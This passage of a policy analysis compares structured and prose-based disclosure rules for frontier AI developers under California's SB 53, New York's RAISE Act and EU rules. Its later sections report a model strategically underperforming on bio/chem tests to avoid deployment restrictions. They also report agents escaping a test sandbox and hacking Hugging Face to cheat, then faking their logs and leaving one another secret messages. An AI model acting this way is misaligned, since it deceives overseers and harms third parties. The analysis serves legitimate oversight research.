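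Other scorers put Google DeepMind ahead. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than the frameworks, gave it 20 per cent and Meta 5. Both results may be fair, because the scorers counted different things and the companies' documents had no common fields. The framework study took more than 100,000 words of reasoning to score just over 100 pages. SaferAI, the nonprofit that published the study, discloses in it that it helped write the third-placed framework, which belongs to the Emirati company G42.

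The researchers left out model cards, partly because their depth varies even between models from the same company. Studies of model cards support that decision. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 cards and found technical categories in more than 90 per cent of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the amount of safety vocabulary in a card depended more on which company had written it than on the model's popularity or technical features. A difference in length between two companies' safety sections may therefore reflect house style.

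### One company, two versions

Comparing a company with its own past should be easier, since the headings mostly stay the same. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of twelve developers' published frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each material change, such as a raised threshold or a "must" that became a "may", Zhu asked whether a reader would learn of it from the developer's own account of the revision alone.

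Developers fully described about 36 per cent of the changes. They mentioned another 34 per cent without making clear what had changed or in which direction, and left out the other 30 per cent. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers did not fully describe 70 per cent of those, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. An AI model did most of the coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentages may be imprecise.

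California's law requires a company to justify any "material modification" to its framework but does not define the term (DLA Piper, 2025). Zhu argues that a justification is the wrong document to require, because it explains why a framework changed but need not list what changed. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with each revision of its main safety policy since version 2.2. Zhu traced one of those revisions in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The marked-up copy showed all five, while the changelog and version history fully described only three.

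A list of changes could use fixed fields for the old wording, the new wording and the direction of change for each commitment. Even a version number would help. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with altered text at the same web address, or under the same version label, without giving it a new identifier, so two people could have downloaded different frameworks with the same name.

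### Common questions, free answers

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which the OECD administers, is something like a trial of set topics with free answers. It opened in February 2025. Organisations that build or use advanced AI volunteer to answer 39 questions under seven headings, at whatever length they like. One stated aim is to make their risk measures comparable.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025, and also draws on a survey of 110 people and interviews with others. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, one focused on a particular model, and ten combined the two. A third relied heavily on links to other documents, which can change after a report appears. Few included numbers such as error rates, and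 most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones.

The questions were partly to blame, because many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which invites a yes and a general description. On privacy, for example, companies confirmed that they had policies but gave little detail. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny, which had the staff to answer more fully, sometimes gave less detail and pointed to their own published documents instead.

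The Hiroshima results suggest that common headings alone won't make answers comparable in California's and New York's summaries, which also put a free-form answer under each heading. The comparison isn't exact, because the Hiroshima reports are voluntary and a law with penalties may get fuller answers. Some of the variety in the Hiroshima reports also comes from the mix of respondents, which included telephone companies and consultancies as well as model developers.

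Participants wanted more structure and suggested drop-down menus and set response options, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. They were less keen on being ranked. University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 of the organisations heard objections to a proposal to score the reports. Bogen and colleagues recommended a mix of structured and open questions, with some quantitative measures.

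The OECD released version 2.0 of the framework in May 2026. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies report on AI risks, describes it as an improvement but argues that reporting frameworks should require companies to name the risks they face and link each safeguard to one of them. Otherwise a company can describe its whole risk management process without naming any risks.

### Company accounts and mine safety

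Financial reporting has dealt with these problems for much longer. In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to require listed companies to tag the figures in their financial statements in a machine-readable format called XBRL. Each company's net income carries the same tag, so a computer can collect the figure from thousands of filings. If no standard tag fits, a company may create its own.

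*Flex or Break?*, a 2011 article by Roger Debreceny and colleagues, examined company-made tags in early filings and found that about 40 per cent duplicated a standard tag. A program searching for the standard tag will miss those figures, though a person can still read them. A form for AI tests would have the same weakness if companies could enter the names of tests they had designed themselves. A list of common tests, with a box for explaining why none of them fits, would at least discourage companies from inventing tests needlessly.

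Tags also affected investors and the companies. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Brian Miller and Hal White found in a 2014 study that the gap between buying and selling prices for the companies' shares widened around their annual reports in the first year, a sign that some investors had gained an advantage. Investors with the tools to process the data probably benefited first. In a 2019 study, Blankespoor found that companies put more numbers in the notes to their accounts once they had to tag the notes in detail.

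The prose in annual reports got worse over roughly the same period. In a 2017 study, Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence analysed the reports that American companies filed from 1996 to 2013. The typical report roughly doubled in length and became more repetitive and harder to read, with less specific detail and more boilerplate (stock phrases that many companies share). They used software that sorts text into topics by the words that occur together, and traced almost all the growth to three of 150 topics: fair value, internal controls and risk factors. New requirements explained most of the growth.

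The risk factors section of an annual report is the nearest equivalent to California's safety summaries, since both are compulsory narratives about what might go wrong. A company can fill this section with general dangers and copy most of it the following year. The AI rules are too new to show a trend, and a few developers' reports will get closer attention than thousands of annual reports. Even so, readers should be wary of treating length as a sign of good governance. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which studies what companies write about AI in their annual reports, warns that a company that writes a lot about AI risk is not necessarily better governed than one that writes nothing, and may just face more scrutiny.

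Comparable figures can also change what companies do. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mine owners that report to the SEC must include their mines' safety records, such as citations for violations, in their financial reports. The government had already published these records online. In a 2017 study, Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared these owners' mines with mines that had other owners, before and after the change. They found that the requirement reduced citations by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, and lowered labour productivity by about 0.9 per cent.

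The study shows the effect of putting named companies' figures where investors and managers will see them. It doesn't show what happens when figures replace prose, because the safety records were standardised both before and after the law. Government inspectors issued the citations, whereas AI developers would report their own scores. California's anonymous yearly incident summary is unlikely to have a similar effect, because no single company has to answer for it.

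### When a test wears out

One objection to numerical fields is that the tests go out of date while the rule stays the same. Trade groups warned the Commerce Department about this in 2024, and it has since happened to two well-known benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software faults, and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability properly. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page *SWE-bench Verified*.

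The other benchmark, the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics problems, became too easy. The best score was about 5 per cent when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that month. If a law had named either test in 2025, developers would now be reporting scores that do little to distinguish one leading model from another.

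But a form on which each company names its own test, like the one imagined for New York, would have outlasted both benchmarks. The regulator could keep a separate list of recommended tests and revise it every year. When it replaced a test, it could ask companies to report results on both the old and new tests for one year, so readers could connect the two series. The transparency index had no such overlap in 2025.

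A narrative disclosure can also rely on a bad test. The statement "Our model performs strongly on standard coding tests" may be based entirely on SWE-bench Verified. If the company had named the test in a fixed field, readers could have discarded every affected score on the day an audit found problems with the test.

The objection is more serious in California, where only legislators could change a list of tests written into SB 53.

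When every model scores 97 per cent on a biology test, the scores can't rank the models, but they can still show whether a company should have acted. If a company had promised extra safeguards at 70 per cent, a score of 97 shows that they were due.

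## Checking whether a report is true

A biology score of 97 per cent shows that safeguards were due, but only if the company reported it truthfully. Some outsiders can check this better than others. The table ranks five hypothetical statements from easiest to hardest to refute.

| Statement | What would show it false | Record or re-test needed | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We released the model on 3 March" | Customers were using it in February | Archived web pages, customers' accounts | Anyone |
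| "Training took 1.0 × 10^26 operations" | The machines could not have done that much, or did far more | Job logs, chip purchase or rental records, power bills | The company, its cloud supplier, a regulator that asks |
| "Untrained people scored 62 per cent with the model" | The saved answers give a different average | Answers, marking guide, the exact model version | The company, or a tester with access |
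| "The model did not reach our threshold" | Someone gets it to do what the threshold describes | The threshold's wording, all test results, further attempts with better tools | A tester with access, but a failed attempt proves little |
| "We followed our framework" | One broken promise | A record for every promise | Mostly the company |

An auditor who re-marks the original answers from the biology test should get almost exactly the reported 62 per cent. Repeating the test with new people might give 58 or 66 by chance, so it would expose only a large error. Re-marking is also cheaper, but it is only possible if the company kept the answers.

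One test in which a model reaches a threshold disproves a company's claim that it did not, but no number of tests in which it falls short proves the claim. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to comply with California's law, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. OpenAI decides by "holistic judgment" whether the model has reached a threshold, so an outsider who got a higher score would have evidence against the decision but would not have disproved it.

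The model's own behaviour can also spoil a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the system card for a coding model released in February 2026, reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found the model sometimes underperformed strategically on questions about biology or chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

An outsider can sometimes refute the claim "We followed our framework" by checking online, if the company promised in its framework to publish something and hasn't. Confirming the claim takes much more work. One revision of Anthropic's safety policy that Zhu traced involved 61 commitments, so an auditor would need evidence on all of them.

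### Fifty thousand chips for sixty days

Two reported numbers can check each other. Suppose a company reports a cluster of 50,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, and a 60-day training run that had the whole cluster to itself. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40 per cent use, the run would perform:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (60 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

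At full speed, this cluster could perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 60 days, so a reported run of 1.0 × 10^26 is plausible and one of 4 × 10^26 is impossible. A run of 2 × 10^25 would have used only about 8 per cent of that capacity, and a regulator could reasonably ask how the rest was used.

The check is weakest near the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. This run crosses the threshold only if use exceeds 38.6 per cent. A company that claimed 37 per cent would calculate about 9.6 × 10^25 and fall outside both laws, and the regulator could not tell from the size of the cluster whether the claim was right. It would need the job logs. It would also need to know how the company counted operations, since chip makers quote higher speeds for less precise arithmetic.

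No rule now in force collects both figures, and California and New York collect neither. The Commerce Department's proposal covered both clusters and training runs, but the bureau would have had to ask for the numbers in its follow-up questions. The company would have had to notify the bureau of the run but not of the cluster, whose top speed of 5 × 10^19 operations a second is half the reporting threshold for clusters.

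The EU's Model Documentation Form has fields for training operations, training time and energy use, but not for the number of chips. A reader can instead check the reported operations against the reported energy. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run of 10^26 operations uses about 100,000 megawatt-hours, or one for every 10^21 operations. A developer that reported the same energy but a tenth of the operations would have either very inefficient machines or a wrong number in its report. The check is impossible if the developer entered "N/A" for energy.

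### What the state laws punish

SB 53 and the New York State Senate bill text ban frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Both also ban large developers from making such statements about carrying out or complying with their frameworks. The good-faith exception applies only if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances.

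Because the bans concern risk, they probably don't cover the statements in the table that are easiest to check. A false release date isn't a false statement about catastrophic risk, and a false count of training operations might not be either. A prosecutor could argue that a report with a wrong date is a separate violation because it is not a "compliant document", but that argument is untested.

Both acts fine only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about risk breaks the law but can't be fined under either act. The maximum fine is a million dollars per violation, rising to three million for later violations in New York. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a watchdog group that finds a false statement can publicise it but can't sue the company under either act.

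New York's $1,000 daily fine for failing to register also applies to each day that a company leaves false information in its disclosure statement uncorrected. The regulator can impose the fine after a hearing, without suing. The error need not be material, and the clause has no good-faith exception. This fine is the simplest remedy for a false report, and it applies to information about names, addresses and owners.

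The redaction rules are the same in both states. A company may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The duty to keep information covers only what the company has redacted. A company that publishes its test questions with the dangerous ones blacked out must keep those questions. But if it writes "the model stayed below our threshold" without mentioning the questions, it has redacted nothing, and neither act requires it to keep the questions. Companies that want to leave little evidence therefore have a reason to write short summaries. Under the EU Code, by contrast, companies keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after a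 model reaches the market.

### Is vague prose safer for the company?

Suppose the people in the biology test really scored 72 per cent, and a company reported one of these:

> Average score, untrained participants with model access: 62 per cent.

> The model gave untrained people limited help.

Checking the saved answers would disprove the number in an afternoon, but it wouldn't disprove the word "limited", because nobody knows which score would count as more than limited. A prosecutor could still call the sentence misleading, but would have to show that it gave readers the wrong impression. An email in which the company's own scientists called the help substantial would be enough to show that.

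The good-faith exception narrows the gap between the two formats, because a company that typed 62 instead of 72 can claim an honest mistake, and the wrong number alone doesn't disprove that. The email about "limited help" would be evidence that the sentence was misleading and that the company knew it. A fixed field makes it easier to prove a statement false, but proving bad faith takes internal records in either format.

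In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about documents for a share offering, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. If a California court reasoned the same way, "we consider the remaining risk low" could be misleading when the company had run no test. But such a case would be slow and its outcome uncertain.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

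The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its own rules, meaning it might automate serious hacking. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports the group's argument that the High rating called for special safeguards and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. These safeguards protect against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work.

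The rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and they mention the subject in three places:

| Place | Wording for a model with High cyber ability |
|---|---|
| Column on risks | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its ability to track every other risk |
| Column on safeguards | "Require" safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy |
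| Separate table, row on long-range autonomy | If a model is High in any tracked category, "require" a safeguards report on misalignment |

Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. The Midas Project follows the column on safeguards, under which a High rating is enough to require the extra protection. OpenAI applies the condition in the column on risks to the safeguards too, so that a model rated High needs the extra protection only if it also has long-range autonomy.

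OpenAI made this argument in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and that it would make the intended meaning explicit in later versions. It told Nolan that it was confident of its compliance with SB 53. A spokesperson added that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed.

The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one, since the safeguards column contains no condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from before the dispute, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also said on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. In OpenAI's favour, the risks column gives a reason for the safeguard that depends on autonomy. The safeguards column's heading also calls its entries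 "guidelines", which helps OpenAI a little.

The two sides hardly disagree on the facts. OpenAI wrote in the card that it monitored internal use only after the event, and that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the Midas Project has read the rule correctly, OpenAI came close to admitting the breach in the card. Job logs or saved test answers would not help an investigator much in this case.

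OpenAI's reading raises the question of whether the model had long-range autonomy, which is harder to settle. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't show that the model lacked it, especially as an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. The card has evidence on both sides. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis, but the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks.

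A framework with the rule in fixed fields would have exposed the problem before the release:

> Trigger: High cyber ability. Also requires long-range autonomy? (yes/no). Test for autonomy: ____

OpenAI would have had to choose an answer for the second field and either leave the third blank or fill it with a proxy. The choice would still have been OpenAI's, because SB 53 lets companies write their own rules.

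The note in the system card also raises the question of whether OpenAI had materially modified its framework, in which case SB 53 would have required it to publish a justification. OpenAI presented the note as a clarification, but a reader who had taken the safeguards column literally would see it as removing a requirement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that without change logs and justifications, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment.

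California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Nolan's report mentions no formal filing.

### Three missing tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI also kept its Preparedness Framework, which it says covers practices that may go beyond what the law requires. A company can thus keep its stricter promises in a document that it doesn't present as the legally binding one.

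The new framework sorts cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks into tiers from 1 to 3. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 again, because the system cards for three later releases (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra) gave no tiers. Forlini (2026) confirmed in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the tiers were missing. OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

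A tier is a choice from a list, so anyone who opened the cards could see that it was missing. That made this accusation much easier to check than the one in February. It is less clear whether the omission broke the law, because OpenAI promises in its framework to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

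Readers can fill in the gap on cybersecurity themselves, because OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in that category under the Preparedness Framework, and the definition of Critical is almost word for word the definition of Tier 3. They can't do this for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't rate as a category of its own.

### What an auditor needs

Illinois' SB 315 will require yearly audits from 2027, and California passed separate legislation on AI auditors in 2026. An audit's value under any of these laws will depend heavily on what the auditor can see.

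Suppose a company's framework promises that its security team will review every internal deployment of a new model, and the company makes 200 deployments in a year. An auditor who reads only the framework learns what the company promised. If the company also had to report the number of deployments and reviews in fixed fields, and it honestly entered 200 and 198, the auditor would see that two reviews were missing. To check that the entries were accurate, the auditor would need the review records.

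If the auditor picks 25 deployments at random and 20 of the 200 reviews are missing, the chance of finding at least one missing review is about 94 per cent. If only two are missing, the chance falls to about 23 per cent. A sample of this size will therefore usually detect frequent skipping of reviews but will often miss occasional lapses.

Auditors need the raw records, and fields help them decide which ones to examine. But the records are of little use without a precise promise to check them against. For example, an auditor with every file on GPT-5.3-Codex would still have had to decide which column of the table to follow.

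Access to a model can replace many of the records otherwise needed to check claims about its abilities or safeguards. Testers working for OpenAI spent 1,375 hours trying to get past one layer of the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards and found six methods that worked on every sample request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built its own method in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts at each request, the method succeeded on about 78 per cent of a set of forbidden cyber requests.

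Employees already have access to many of the records. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General that their company has broken the act, if they have reasonable cause to believe it has.

Even a prosecutor may struggle to get raw records. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and the company said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

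In November Bonta sued OpenAI under public nuisance and unfair competition law. In the complaint, he alleges that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the passage and notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one.

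California also alleges in its suit that OpenAI's promises about safety are deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the suit succeeds, vague assurances may carry more legal risk under California's general business law than companies expected under SB 53.

### The AI Office's first requests

The EU gives its officials stronger powers. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information under the AI Act. If these are not enough, it can test a model itself, through its programming interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to help. A company that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

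For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum would be 600 million euros. The EU rule also covers any information that the AI Office formally requests, so it would cover a false count of training operations, which the state bans may not. The EU's standard of fault is closer to California's than it looks, because a careless statement is also unlikely to be "reasonable under the circumstances" in California.

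The AI Office sent its first binding requests to companies that had no detailed summary of their training data, and to identify them it only had to check whether the document existed. Checking whether a published summary is accurate would require the companies' collection logs or a search of the data itself.

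## Noticing a risk the form did not foresee

Auditors and investigators can check only what a company has claimed, so they cannot check a risk that nobody mentions. A closed list can include only the risks its drafters thought of, but free text lets a company report others, as the passage about shortened answers in the fictional biology test showed.

Narrative disclosure helps only if an engineer notices the odd behaviour, the company chooses to report it, and someone outside reads the report and sees why it matters. If each step succeeded six times in ten, about a fifth of unforeseen risks would be recognised outside the company (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22). Even that figure assumes that the rule covers the subject.

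### Room for an unlisted risk

| Instrument | Opening | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal | "Other information" on safety, reliability or national security | The bureau asks a broad enough question |
| SB 53 | Encouragement to match or exceed best practice in transparency reports | The company volunteers it |
| RAISE Act | The same, plus the regulator's possible power to add requirements | The company volunteers it, or DIGIT makes a rule |
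| EU Code | Duty to look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones | The company finds the risk and judges it systemic |

The Commerce proposal's topic on red-team results was also broad enough to include unexpected findings, because the Federal Register notice defines red-teaming as a search for flaws that include "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". Under the proposed rule, the bureau could have asked every company what its tests had found that it did not expect, but it was not required to ask.

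The EU Code is the only one of the four that requires companies to look for risks beyond those it names. A company must list other risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, drawing on what it knows about similar models and past incidents. Its evaluations must include open-ended testing meant to bring out unexpected behaviour.

California and New York leave much less room for risks the form did not foresee. California's enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), says a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material" and must take one of three forms. A risk that nobody could have foreseen therefore does not qualify.

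Other risks can go unreported because they fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Suppose thousands of copies of one model, each managing a customer's savings, all sold at the same moment and lost those customers five billion dollars. The model would have built no weapon, committed no crime and obeyed its users throughout, so the loss would not meet the definition. The company could also leave this danger out of its published summaries, even though they are written in prose, because they cover only catastrophic risk.

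The yearly review by California's Department of Technology does not cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so nobody has a standing duty to check whether they are still adequate.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), they were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the breach, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced the cause on 21 July.

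Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury or a billion dollars of damage, and this attack came nowhere near that. The fourth concerns deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the case against each of its elements:

| Element | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to defeat controls or monitoring | The models got round restrictions and tried to pass with stolen answers | They may simply have used every means available, and in July outsiders didn't know whether they had hidden anything |
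| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | The test was for hacking skill on a set task | The models were, after all, taking a test |
| It showed materially higher catastrophic risk | The models attacked without human direction | Most gains in ability raise risk a little, and the harm was small |

KQED reads the exclusion for tests as covering OpenAI's evaluation. That reading is hard to reconcile with the statute, where "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, because OpenAI was testing for hacking. The exclusion is sensible, since companies would be discouraged from testing for deception if they had to file an incident report each time they succeeded in provoking it. But it also means that a model can deceive its developer in nearly every such test without triggering an incident report.

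A state official, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, settled the question in practice when he told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported from an independent investigation that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faked logs are strong evidence of deception, so the first element looks much better founded than it did in July, though the third is still doubtful.

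Outsiders learned about the logs only because OpenAI chose to let investigators in. Arnold and Llerena had objected in July that the state laws require this kind of information before the reporting duty applies, even though the duty is supposed to produce it.

If the attack had qualified, the four elements that California and New York require might have looked like this:

The completed form gives the date as 9 July and the reasons as deception of the developer, with increased catastrophic risk. The statement says that models under test reached the internet and entered another company's systems. The answer for internal use is "yes".

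OpenAI's public announcement contained more than that. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, whether earlier incidents should have warned the company, and how soon it alerted the victim.

The EU's nine items would have covered most of these answers, including the chain of events, the root cause and any related near misses. The level of detail must match the severity of the incident, according to act legal. Under the Commerce proposal, any notification from OpenAI would have been due on 15 July, before it announced that its models were responsible. A few weeks later, the bureau could have asked about the attack in confidential follow-up questions.

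California's legislators had partly anticipated such an attack by including escape from human control in both definitions, but they required death or injury before a company had to report it. The state's lawsuit calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It was more surprising that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and some 700 of them joined the attack. A form drafted in 2025 would hardly have had a field for that, and the public got the full account from the investigators' narrative report.

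In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it would probably not cover a separate incident in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI had disclosed that incident a day before announcing its role in the attack.

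Arnold and Llerena prefer a broader reporting trigger, such as information that is unexpected, points to advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or shows a safety failure. Companies would report more, but a company knows best what it expected, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it should have reported something as unexpected.

### Who received a report

There is no public sign that OpenAI filed a report on Hugging Face with any American state. New York's law was not yet in force. California keeps incident reports confidential, so OpenAI could have filed one there voluntarily. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. California's first yearly summary could therefore leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

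Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic informed the European Commission bilaterally before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had found that its models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests. These contacts with the Commission may have been conversations instead of formal reports. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the OpenAI case reportable under the AI Act but warns that future cases may not be. If the Code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach applied, the first report was due by 26 July.

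Other specialists doubt that the act applies, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official has argued that the act can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. By October the Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and demanded details of their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation of both companies.

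The Commission has confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about a different event. Four security researchers had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems were using a German developers' wiki as a noticeboard, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The researchers counted 3,103 agents and 14,666 edits between 11 May and 2 July. The Commission's spokesman wouldn't say when the report had arrived, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI reported the activity before the researchers made it public.

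### Whether the writer notices

People often miss what they are not looking for. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average growth. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, although eye tracking showed that most of those twenty had looked straight at it. A blank page for comments would not have helped them report the gorilla, because they had not noticed it.

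California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says that every major laboratory has had the same problem. Mission Local reports that the company detected irregular activity in May, two months before the attack.

Medical researchers have tested whether forms help or hinder the person writing. Forms mostly help with items that everyone knows should be there. In 2002, Louise Branston and colleagues found in a randomised trial in Wales that guidelines and computerised forms made cancer pathology reports more complete by over a quarter. A 2016 review by Caro Sluijter and colleagues found that such reports generally became more complete when pathologists switched from free text to set headings and answers.

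The results in radiology are more mixed. Annette Johnson and colleagues (2009) compared trainees who switched to point-and-click reporting of brain scans with trainees who kept dictating, and found that the reports of those who switched became less complete and less accurate. But a checklist can direct attention to places that a tired reader would skip, and in a 2014 study by Edward Lin and colleagues, trainees who used one for neck scans missed fewer findings than they did with free dictation.

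These studies offer little direct evidence on unexpected findings, because researchers usually score a report against a list of expected items. A doctor who stopped mentioning findings that aren't on the list would get the same score. Forms could therefore improve the measured part of a report while making the rest worse, but the trials don't show that they do.

A company can also notice a risk because of another company's report. After OpenAI published a free-text account of something it had not expected, Anthropic, apparently prompted by that announcement, searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

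### Whether the company tells

Aviation has the best-known system for collecting reports of unforeseen hazards. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

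In response, the US aviation regulator and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics fill in fields for facts such as aircraft type, altitude and weather, then describe what happened in their own words. They now send in about 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and a pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

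AI developers have less reason to be open. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that volunteers information faces more scrutiny than one that stays silent. They also warn that if a company's duty to report depends on its having done a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, the company gains by assessing less. California's reporting rule for internal use works this way. The EU comes closer to the aviation model by assuring companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not waive penalties.

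Some companies disclose unlisted events anyway. OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident and its part in the Hugging Face attack, although by the state's reading California required neither disclosure. Anthropic disclosed its three cases. These are the clearest examples of outsiders learning of such events from the developer. Hugging Face had already published the attack on its systems, however, so what OpenAI added there was the cause.

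California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how much a voluntary account can leave out. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. The state has not proved this, and most of the incidents may have been minor. If the figures are right, OpenAI had told the public about roughly a third of them.

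A company can set limits even on an independent account. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Only the last week of the activity on the German wiki fell within that period.

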